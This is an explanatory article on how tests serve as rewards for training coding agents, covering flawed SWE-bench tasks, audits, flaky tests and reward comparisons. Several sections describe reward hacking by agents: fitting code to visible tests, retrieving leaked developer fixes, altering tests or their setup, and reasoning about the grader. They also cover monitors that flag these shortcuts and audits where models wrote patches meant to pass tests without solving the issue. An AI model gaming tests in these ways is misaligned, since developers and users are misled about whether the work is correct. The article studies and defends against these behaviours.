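Developers make the same mistake because they write tests to confirm their own fix and have no reason to make those tests accept every other working fix. Suppose the author of `last_n` had put the zero check in a new helper function, `is_empty_request`, and written a test that imported it. The rewrite and nearly every other correct patch would fail because they have no function with that name.

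OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a task from the code checker pylint that asks for type hints to appear in generated diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail with an import error before any test of the diagrams runs.

OpenAI's audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, namely those that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

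| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular implementation details ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out ("wide" tests) | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

Tests can check more than the task description asks for, as in one SymPy task. The developer's pull request fixed three issues in one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

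The 59.4% figure applies only to the sample OpenAI picked, which consisted of problems that a strong model kept failing. Bad tests are one cause of such failures, so the sample was bound to contain many of them. Even if the remaining 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. Three engineers had independently reviewed each of these problems in 2024 to remove those with this kind of fault.

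A model can also pass the tests on such a problem by reproducing a fix from its training data rather than through skill. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so the real change was evidently in its training data.

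OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and withdrew that advice five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents with access to the repositories investigated them. A researcher then made the final judgement and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task separately and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

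"Broken" tasks here include those with overly strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions, or tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, because the tests are lax or because the models guess or have memorized what the tests require.

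### Loosening the tests

Both OpenAI audits took a lot of expert time. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried a method that takes less. Two language models read each task's description and tests, without seeing the repository or the reference patch, and judge whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. A task counts as too strict only if both models flag it. On tasks that human reviewers had already labeled, the pair caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro.

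In one flagged task, a date-selection form in Django crashes when someone submits a very large year. Stopping the crash would resolve the issue as written, but the test also requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the strict requirements in the flagged Verified tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix. Of these, 61% passed, but this doesn't prove that most of them were correct, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When the model had to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected missed a related case.

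The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests reject a lot of valid work. It doesn't show how much, because a loosened test may also accept wrong work. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests accepts any absolute file path containing the name pylint, even if the path is wrong. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, or up to 12 percentage points, which they present as an upper limit.

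On the same benchmark, stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score by 16.6 points, and looser tests could raise scores by up to 12. These errors don't cancel out in training because they affect different tasks. Suppose ten attempts at the pylint task are all correct, but only one happens to use the function name the tests expect, `get_annotation`. That attempt gets an advantage of 3 and the other nine get −0.33 each, so the model learns to guess names.

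Golubev and colleagues removed tasks whose tests fail because of missing names or imports, since the agent would have to guess an identifier. This filter would catch the pylint task but not the date form, where the test runs normally and fails because the answer is wrong.

### Misread logs and unstable tests

Even a well-designed test is useful only if the grading program reports its result correctly. SWE-bench runs a project's tests, saves the printed log and extracts each test's name and result with a short parser written for that project. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that these parsers often failed. In some Django logs, a test's name is on one line and its description and result are on the next. The parser mistook the description for the name, so the list of tests that a patch had to pass included "Regression for #9362".

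Correcting the parsers meant changing the test lists of 271 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (54.2%). Most of the errors in these lists did not affect the results, since a test with the wrong name still passes or fails. But 79 patches that SWE-bench had recorded as passing had actually failed. Wu, Feng and colleagues mention a worse case from early automatic program repair, in which a patched PHP interpreter was used in evaluating its own tests.

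A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Golubev and colleagues ran each test 50 times to find flaky ones, which they attribute mainly to calls to outside services and small inaccuracies in decimal arithmetic. Reading a test does not reliably show whether it is flaky. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code? (2026)*, reviewers thought they could recognise a test that relied on the order of an unordered collection, but not one that failed because the code under test had changed some shared value, since nothing in the test shows this.

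Differences in the computer set-up, such as another version of Python, can also cause failures. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports results on only the 484 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own machines.

The all-or-nothing rule magnifies small amounts of flakiness. If a task has 200 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch fails at least one of them 18% of the time. Flaky tests are also hard to find, because a test that fails in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of passing 50 times in a row.

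If one of ten correct attempts fails at random, that attempt gets an advantage of −3. Without the failure, the group would have had no effect on the model. Because such errors are random, they tend to average out over many tasks. But a test that requires "0-0-0", or never includes a list of four items, gives the same wrong result every time the task comes up.

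## What agents learn when tests are the reward

A benchmark uses tests to grade finished patches, whereas training uses them to decide which behaviour to reinforce. A gap in the tests that affects few ordinary patches therefore matters more in training, because every incorrect patch that passes because of it earns the full reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores high without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

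Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the `last_n` bug. One is the special case, and the other 15 fail. Under GRPO, the special case gets an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the failed attempts were the rewrite instead, the special case would get only 0.88, the same as each rewrite. Rewarding test passes therefore favours neither fix over the other, and it reinforces the special case most strongly on bugs that the model can't yet fix properly.

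*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned about possible shortcuts from their instructions or from documents they were trained on earlier. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then produced reward hacking in all four. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. This is evidence that training readily reinforces shortcuts a model already knows, but weaker evidence of how soon a model would discover one on its own.

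### Seven kinds of shortcut

Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no single reward will be enough for coding agents. A good reward has to be practical to use at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to exploit, and the team thinks most methods meet only two of these requirements. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges also scale well and are more faithful, but they are easier to fool. Expert reviewers are too slow. Training makes the problem worse because the model learns to exploit any difference between the reward and the user's intention. The team concludes that developers must keep changing the reward as the agent improves.

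To find out how often agents use shortcuts, the team ran an automated review of training-task attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of its models. The review covered the full record of each attempt, including commands, files opened, network use and edits. On average, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
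| Searching the project's local history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up outside information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Obtaining the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The special case belongs in the first row, the most common kind. But these categories are broad, and the team calls the behaviours "hacking-susceptible" rather than hacks, so the shares are not rates of confirmed cheating. One of the team's examples of changing the tests is an agent that adds a new test file to reproduce the bug, which programmers do routinely.

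Five of the seven behaviours have a below-average pass rate. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its earlier clean-up of the environments made those shortcuts less likely to earn reward. The low rates could also arise because agents turn to shortcuts when a task is hard. If honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time and shortcuts pass 50%, the shortcuts fall below the overall average of 60%, but GRPO still reinforces them because it compares attempts at the same task. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

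### What the countermeasures achieved

The Qwen Team first tried to remove bad tasks. A language-model agent explored each task's repository and judged whether the description was clear and whether the tests matched it. In one rejected task, the whole description was "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for an unrelated operator. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to have such faults. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

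Better tasks don't stop an agent from taking shortcuts, so the team also added a behaviour monitor. It checks the record of each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns and penalises the parts that match. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent inspects new attempts, and the team adds any recurring shortcut to the list. The table compares models trained without and with the monitor. Its last column is the sum of the other two.

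| Benchmark | Passed, no shortcut flagged | Passed, shortcut flagged | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

The model's total pass rate was lower with the monitor on all three benchmarks, but without the monitor, more than half of its passes on SWE-bench Verified involved a flagged shortcut.

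The rise in the first column probably overstates the improvement in skill, because the model trained without the monitor gets no credit for a flagged pass even if it could have fixed the bug without a shortcut. The same monitor supplied both the penalty in training and the flags in this comparison, so a model that had learned shortcuts the monitor misses would get as few flags as one that used none. Updating the list reduces this risk, but an independent review of the attempts would be better evidence.

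The training curves are harder to dismiss. Without the monitor, the share of unflagged passes fell sharply late in training while the total pass rate stayed high. This supports the paper's claim that a reward can work at first and fail later, but not its stronger claim that reward hacking is inevitable. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular program, and proving the rewrite of `last_n` correct would take only a few lines.

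### When the agent can find the developer's fix

Agents can sometimes still find the developer's fix after later commits are deleted from a repository's history. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the use of leaked fixes as a recurring failure in repair tasks. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents started retrieving fixes again late in training despite the standard clean-up, and stopped after the model's developers added a stronger block.

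Functional tests can't detect when an agent retrieves an existing fix instead of writing its own, because the retrieved patch is correct. Rewarding this teaches the model to look for existing fixes, which doesn't help with bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

Similarity rewards would give an agent even more reason to retrieve the developer's patch, because a copy of it scores higher than a correct fix written differently. The model in SWE-RL couldn't retrieve anything during training because it had no tools, but an agent trained with the same reward might.

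Xiaomi's developers removed leftover files that could reveal a fix and cut the environments off from the network. They then had another agent search for remaining leaks. It found many that the developers had not seen in training, and they repeated the clean-up until it found none. They also audit attempts during training, and when they confirm that an attempt involved reward hacking, they set its reward to 0 and recompute the group's advantages.

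Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains one retrieved fix, one honest fix and 14 failures. Before the correction, both successful attempts get an advantage of 2.65. Setting the retrieved fix's reward to 0 changes its advantage to −0.26 and raises the honest fix's to 3.87. But if the retrieved fix is the only success, every reward in the group becomes 0, and the model gets no signal to avoid retrieval. The Qwen Team's monitor penalises retrieval directly, so it can discourage the behaviour even in that case.

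### How many wrong patches the tests would accept

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026, since revised) measures what the tests would allow if a model tried to cheat, whereas the studies so far count what agents did. Rajan asked language models to write patches that pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issue, then ran each patch that passed, along with the reference patch, on further inputs. Rajan counts a task as hackable if a passing patch behaves differently from the reference.

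| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A task that looks safe with one model may be hackable by its successor.

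The first version of the audit put the share of hackable tasks at 28.6% instead of 22.4%. For three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable, the only attempted exploits that passed had reproduced the developer's own fix. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference patch, 31% of its attempted exploits that passed were the real fix.

PatchDiff's results showed that a difference from the reference doesn't prove a patch is wrong, so the last column is safer to rely on. The sample is also narrow, since all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

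Rajan also examined attempts that developers had already used to train models. The SWE-smith collection includes only attempts whose patches passed the tests. Of 873 such patches, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the reference on a case that the issue describes, and a language model judged 60 of those (6.9% of all 873) to be wrong. In one of the 60, a function loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to load. The share judged wrong was 5.4% in a second collection, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a third, Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces.

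No person labelled any of these cases. A second model agreed with 56 of the 60 verdicts and judged another 32 patches wrong, so the SWE-smith rate could be from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on which verdicts are counted. Even the upper figure is far below the 57.8% of tasks that a determined attacker could exploit. The first rate is a share of patches and the second a share of tasks, but they suggest that most tests leave much more room for cheating than agents had used, and reinforcement learning gives agents a reason to use it.

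### Keeping the tests out of reach

An agent can't gain reward by changing the tests if the grader uses its own copy. In *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the grading program restores the original code in a separate workspace before each run, applies the agent's patch and then adds the tests. A patch that would modify the tests gets a reward of 0. While training the repairing agent, Tao, Peng and colleagues also hid the test's source code and showed the agent only the output.

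Hiding the test makes it harder for an agent to write code that works only for the tested input, although the issue text may give the same example. If the bug report for `last_n` mentions the list `[1, 2, 3]`, an agent could still special-case that list. Hiding a weak test also does not make it check more of the code's behavior.

### Training models to write stronger tests

An agent that writes tests for its own patch is likely to repeat its mistakes in the tests. If it overlooks the case of an empty list when fixing a bug, it will probably miss it when testing the fix. Tao and colleagues therefore use two agents. One is given the issue and the old code and writes a test, which must fail on the old code. The other repairs the code and gets up to five rounds of feedback from that test, which it can't change.

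They train the test-writing agent with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{if it submits no valid test} \\ 0 & \text{if the test passes on the old code or fails on the reference} \\ 0.2 & \text{if neither applies and } B < 0.8 \\ 0.5 & \text{if neither applies and } 0.8 \le B < 1 \\ 1 & \text{if neither applies and } B = 1 \end{cases}$$

$B$ is the average of two shares, measured on up to eight other patches for the same task: the share of correct patches that the test accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. (Unusually long attempts get half of any positive reward.)

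The benchmark's official tests determine which patches count as correct, so the reward can train a model to match those tests but not to improve on them where they are wrong. It can even penalise a better test. Suppose the other patches are the four candidates for `last_n`, and the official tests are the two from the running example, which label the rewrite and the special case correct. A new test that uses a four-item list and `n` = 0 would rightly reject the special case, but the formula counts this as a mistake. $B$ is then the average of 1/2 and 1, or 0.75, and the reward is 0.2, whereas a copy of the developer's test would get 1.

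Matching them is still worthwhile. The share of issues for which the agent wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the reference rose from 22.2% to 39.6% after fine-tuning on examples from a stronger model, and to 62.2% after reinforcement learning. The effect on repairs depended on the quality of the tests:

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
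| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the trained pair of test-writing and repair agents solved 11.4 percentage points more tasks than the untrained repair agent alone. Training the repair agent accounted for 7.1 of those points, and the pair used more computation to gain the remaining 4.3. Bad tests were worse than none because they led the repair agent to revise patches towards the wrong behaviour. The test-writing agent, trained only on Python, succeeded on 66.7% of Rust tasks but just 2.4% of Java tasks.

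*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both the patch and the test. A program alters the patch in many ways, such as by changing a boundary or a value, and keeps the versions that the official tests reject. It adds the wrong patches from the model's other attempts at the task. The test earns a reward for each of these wrong patches it detects and a bonus for detecting them all. It receives a penalty for accepting the model's own patch when that patch is wrong, and half that penalty for rejecting it when it is right.

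Correctness is worth 3 points, and everything else combined can vary by at most 2.6, so a correct patch always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. PPOCoder's sum did not guarantee this.

Mohsin and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for correctness alone, from the same starting point and with the same number of attempts. They ran each model's tests on a fixed collection of patches. Of the patches that the correctness-only model's tests accepted, 28.5% were correct, compared with 41.7% for the model with the full reward. That is a clear improvement, but most of the accepted patches were still wrong. The full reward also raised the share of issues solved from 39.6% to 43.0%, a difference of about nine issues out of 270, which is small enough to be partly luck.

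The tests were best at detecting the kinds of error that the model had trained on. They rejected 91% of wrong versions made with the alterations used in training, but only 74% of wrong patches that other models had written while trying to fix the bug. They accepted only 78% of correct alternative patches. Adding a penalty for rejecting correct work raised this to 84%.

### Repairing tests one at a time

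Defenders of functional tests can reply that people can fix a bad test when they find it. One extra test of `last_n` with a four-item list rejects the special case and any other patch that fails on that input, however it is written, without affecting other tasks. Changing a similarity formula affects every task, and the improved tree comparisons still rank the rewrite last. A trainer could add the rewrite as a second reference patch, but this would help only patches that resemble it, and there are many other correct ways to write the function.

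The audit gives this defence good support. Rajan confirmed 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith collection and, for 290 of them, obtained a new test that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails. Running the tests was essential, because in an earlier trial 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote failed on the reference patch. Another model, which judged the repairs without running them, classified seven of eight tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

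A new test can pass this check and still be too strict. If the new test for `last_n` also requires the reference's result for a negative `n`, it rejects the correct rewrite as well as the patch with the special case. Running the test against several correct patches written in different ways would catch this, if the trainer has them.

Repairs also cover only the faults that someone has found. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch. All 23 now have a test that rejects that patch, but a stronger attacker would probably find more faults.

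The maintainers' work comes to about 50 minutes per task. At that rate, the 807,693 environments Chen and colleagues built would take one engineer 340 years of full-time work. Training sets of that size need automatic repair. For 87.8% of issues, GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model Tao and colleagues tested, wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the reference.

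## Experiments that train the same model on different rewards

Worked examples show which patches a reward favours, but not what a model learns from that reward over thousands of tasks. The most direct way to find out is to train copies of one model on different rewards and keep everything else the same. In the few such experiments, a similarity reward sometimes worked better than a test reward when the model almost never passed the tests, and adding a graded score to the test result seemed to help. Most of the differences are small, though, and some are probably due to chance.

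### A language-model judge against text similarity

Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade project trained models to repair bugs in real repositories without running any code. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the candidate patch matches the reference patch exactly} \\ 0 & \text{if it leaves the code unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if a program cannot parse it} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score $s$ comes from Kimi-Dev-72B, a coding model with 72 billion parameters that acts as the judge. It receives the issue, the relevant files, the reference patch and the candidate patch, and must answer YES or NO. Before writing its answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The reward is the probability of YES, so it can take any value between 0 and 1.

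Despite its name, the "semantic similarity" judge assesses whether the candidate resolves the issue. Under its instructions, the candidate needn't match the reference, and the judge should use its own knowledge. The judge could therefore score the rewrite of `last_n` above the near-copy if it detects the wrong digit.

To compare this judge with text similarity, the researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model with the judge and another with the text measure from SWE-RL. The model had not yet had reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They also trained a version of each with rewards below 0.5 set to 0. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified with four attempts per problem, first with the files that needed changing in the prompt, then with the top four files from an automatic search.

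| Reward used in training | Correct files: average | Correct files: solved at least once | Search results: average | Search results: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Text similarity with cut-off | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Judge | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Judge with cut-off | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

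Without the cut-off, the judge did better than text similarity in every column, but its leads in the averages are only 0.4 and 1.1 points, or about two and five of the 500 problems. The random error in such a difference is about 0.9 points, based on a rough calculation from the solve rates, not counting random variation in training. The judge is probably the better reward, but this experiment is weak evidence of that.

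The choice of tasks may also have helped the judge. The researchers kept only tasks where fewer than four of eight sampled patches had scored above 0.5 for similarity. This filter selects hard tasks, but it may also select tasks where correct patches tend to look unlike the developer's, and text similarity does worst on those.

The cut-off raised the averages for text similarity by 0.2 and 0.4 points and lowered those for the judge by 0.1 and 0.2, but these changes are far smaller than the random error. Nvidia suggests that low text scores are unreliable, while low scores from the judge are still informative. That makes sense, since a judge's scores of 0.1 and 0.4 distinguish a hopeless patch from a doubtful one.

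Nor does a cut-off fix the ranking of the four fixes for `last_n`. On added lines alone, the rewrite's text score of 0.37 becomes 0, the same as for the unchanged code. Its advantage in the group of four then falls from −0.41 to −0.99, so training discourages the only correct patch even more. (On whole patches, it scores 0.53 and just escapes the cut-off.)

Rewarding text similarity added 0.9 points when Nvidia's model had the correct files, compared with about 29 points in SWE-RL's similar test. This fits the view that a crude reward mostly helps a model that can't yet write a well-formed patch, since Nvidia's model evidently could. But using the judge as the reward added only 1.3 points, so the faults of text similarity can't fully explain the small gain.

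In the project's full training run, the repair stage with the judge raised another 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 43.1%, slightly above the 42.2% of DeepSWE-32B, a larger model trained by running tests. A reward without execution can therefore produce a competitive model, but the two systems differ in too many ways for their scores to show which reward is better. The judge was also five times the size of the model it trained, so some of the gain may be knowledge transferred from a model that is better at programming. Nvidia's comparison of rewards did not include a version trained on tests.

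### Tests against similarity on single functions

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared similarity with tests as training rewards, though on short Python programs rather than repositories. They trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. Diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in a flexible order, whereas most language models write from left to right.

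Their similarity reward combines words and structure:

$$s = 0.3\cos(t, t^*) + 0.7\cos(a, a^*)$$

Here $t$ counts sequences of one to three tokens in the candidate, with more weight on the rarer ones. The vector $a$ counts each type of node and each parent-child pair in the syntax tree, and includes the tree's depth. The starred vectors describe the reference. Because this measure counts small pieces, it penalizes differences less than matching whole subtrees does. On the simplified trees for `last_n`, the near-copy scores 1.00 on the structural part, the special case 0.95, the unchanged code 0.94 and the rewrite 0.86. These scores are closer together than in a subtree match, but the rewrite still scores lowest.

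The test reward is the share of tests that a program passes. Three other rewards don't use the reference. The first gives a score of 1 to any answer from which a program can extract code, and the second gives 1 to code with valid syntax. The third, static checking, uses Pylint, which examines code without running it and deducts points for undefined names, unreachable lines, poor style and similar faults. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval (HE), MBPP and LiveCodeBench (LCB), a harder set of competition problems.

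| Reward | DiffuCoder: HE | MBPP | LCB | Dream-Coder: HE | MBPP | LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Any extractable code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |

DiffuCoder scored almost 12 points higher on HumanEval when trained with the similarity reward than with the test reward, but about a point or less lower on the other two benchmarks. Dream-Coder scored higher with the similarity reward on all three, though by only 0.6 points on MBPP.

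### Why a cruder reward can win

A reward is sparse if nearly every attempt gets the same value, and dense if it usually varies. The models in the table trained on a hard set of tasks, and DiffuCoder's test reward stayed near zero throughout training. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of ten contains at least one success less than 10% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups.

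Similarity ranks the attempts in almost every group. Suppose it ranks them usefully in 65 groups out of 100 and harmfully in 35, while tests rank them perfectly but in only 10 of the 100. The model may learn more from similarity if the similarity reward's mistakes differ from task to task and partly cancel out. This advantage shrinks as the model improves. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, 89% of groups of ten contain at least one success, and the test reward is no longer sparse.

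More variation in rewards can also hurt performance. In a different stage of training, Nvidia's researchers gave −1 to programming answers whose reasoning mixed languages, and coding performance got worse. They think this happened because, in groups without a correct answer, a wrong answer in a single language scored 0, which was above the group's average, so training reinforced it. They then gave mixed-language answers 0, the same as any wrong answer.

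The reward for any extractable code carries no information about correctness, and almost every answer soon earned it. Training on it still brought DiffuCoder to 65.2% on HumanEval, half a point behind similarity, and slightly beat similarity on LiveCodeBench with both models. This is another reason to doubt that similarity's advantage came from comparing programs with the reference. Ouyang and colleagues give no scores for the models before this training, so the results don't show whether similarity made DiffuCoder better or training on tests made it worse.

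They also divided the training tasks by how often an existing model had solved them. Similarity was the best single reward for HumanEval after training on easy tasks, whereas static checking was best after training on hard ones. Reward density alone doesn't explain this, because similarity should then have had its biggest advantage on hard tasks, where the tests provide the least information. A likely explanation is that an easy task has few natural solutions, so a correct program tends to resemble the reference. A hard task may allow several algorithms, and similarity penalizes all but one, while static checking doesn't depend on which algorithm a program uses.

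With the similarity reward, the model scored lower on HumanEval after training on easy tasks (63.2%) than after training on hard ones (65.7%). Similarity led on the easy tasks only because the other rewards produced worse results there.

The scoring rule also affects these results, because a problem counts as solved only if three separate answers all pass. If each answer has an 80% chance of passing, all three pass only 51% of the time, so a reward that makes a model more consistent can raise its score without helping it solve anything new. Ouyang and colleagues trained with one fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much scores would vary by chance. Running tests on functions this small also takes little time. Static checking reduced the time per attempt only from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds, so the main practical argument for avoiding execution hardly applies.

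### Adding other scores to the test result

Simply summing the rewards did not reliably improve scores in these experiments. Adding similarity to a reward based on tests, extractable code and valid syntax lowered DiffuCoder's three scores by 3.4, 2.1 and 2.3 points. It raised Dream-Coder's scores by 3.8 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP, and left its LiveCodeBench score unchanged.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra reward terms help when the test reward provides almost no signal and interfere when it is already informative, as they believe it was for DiffuCoder. This is hard to reconcile with their training curves, which show DiffuCoder's test reward near zero.

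Chance may explain more of the pattern. Adding only the reward for extractable code to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 14.9% to 8.9%. Once almost every answer earns this reward, it no longer affects the advantages. It could still have had an effect early in training, but a six-point drop from a nearly constant term suggests that results vary a lot from run to run. Differences of two or three points in this study are therefore weak evidence that one reward works better than another.

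The training curves show a danger in adding reward terms together. The total reward rose with each added term, mostly because the model could easily earn the new points, while the reward from functional tests barely changed. PPOCoder also sums its reward terms, so it has the same weakness.

### A learned grader alone, tests alone, and both

Shum and colleagues combined their scores more carefully, and they trained an agent that works on whole repositories. Their grader, SWE-RM, reads the full record of an attempt along with the final patch and judges whether the agent resolved the issue. It doesn't see the developer's patch. Its score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

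$$g = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

They trained the grader on about 100,000 attempts, which they had labelled by running fail-to-pass tests. For the combined reward, they added its score to the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + g & \text{if the tests show that the issue is resolved} \\ -0.5 + g & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

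Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, a patch that fails the tests can't score above one that passes. The grader mainly separates attempts with the same test result. Suppose it gives the rewrite of `last_n` a score of 0.9, the special case 0.3 and the other two candidates 0.1. With tests alone, the rewrite and the special case both have an advantage of +1. The combined reward raises the rewrite's advantage to +1.35 and lowers the special case's to +0.58.

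Those scores are optimistic, however, because the grader learned from test results. Patches like the special case pass their tests, so they would have been labelled as correct in its training data. The grader may still learn to recognise most such patches if tests usually catch similar ones elsewhere.

The same starting model scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified after training on tests alone and 54.8% after training on the combined reward. With the grader alone, it improved faster at first but levelled off at a weaker result. Shum and colleagues attribute the fast start to the graded scores and the weak finish to the grader's mistakes. The models trained on each reward also took four other benchmarks:

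| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and grader | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Grader alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poor grader alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward led tests alone by three points on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt at each of 500 problems. That lead is about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples. The combined reward also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the other four benchmarks, which makes luck in the evaluation less likely. Luck in the training remains possible because all five results compare the same trained models.

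The grader alone nearly tied with tests alone, which is perhaps the more interesting result because it suggests that a good grader can replace tests for a repository-level agent. But this grader doesn't measure similarity, and it needed tests to produce its training labels. It reduces how often a trainer must run tests, though someone still has to build the environments.

### Why one grader worked and another failed

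A grader that is good at picking the best of several finished patches can still fail as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a grader that raised an agent's score by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to pick patches. When each served as the reward in training, one gave steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

Picking a patch depends only on which one gets the highest score, whereas training uses the score of every attempt. Shum and colleagues therefore use two further measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The successful grader's AUC was 0.095 higher. Calibration means that scores match actual success rates, so that about 70% of the attempts with a score of 0.7 succeed. To measure it, they sort the scores into ten ranges $B_m$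 and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts. The successful grader's error on this measure was about a third of the other's. The finished SWE-RM had an AUC of 0.768 and a calibration error of 0.047 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, so it still put about 23% of the pairs in the wrong order.

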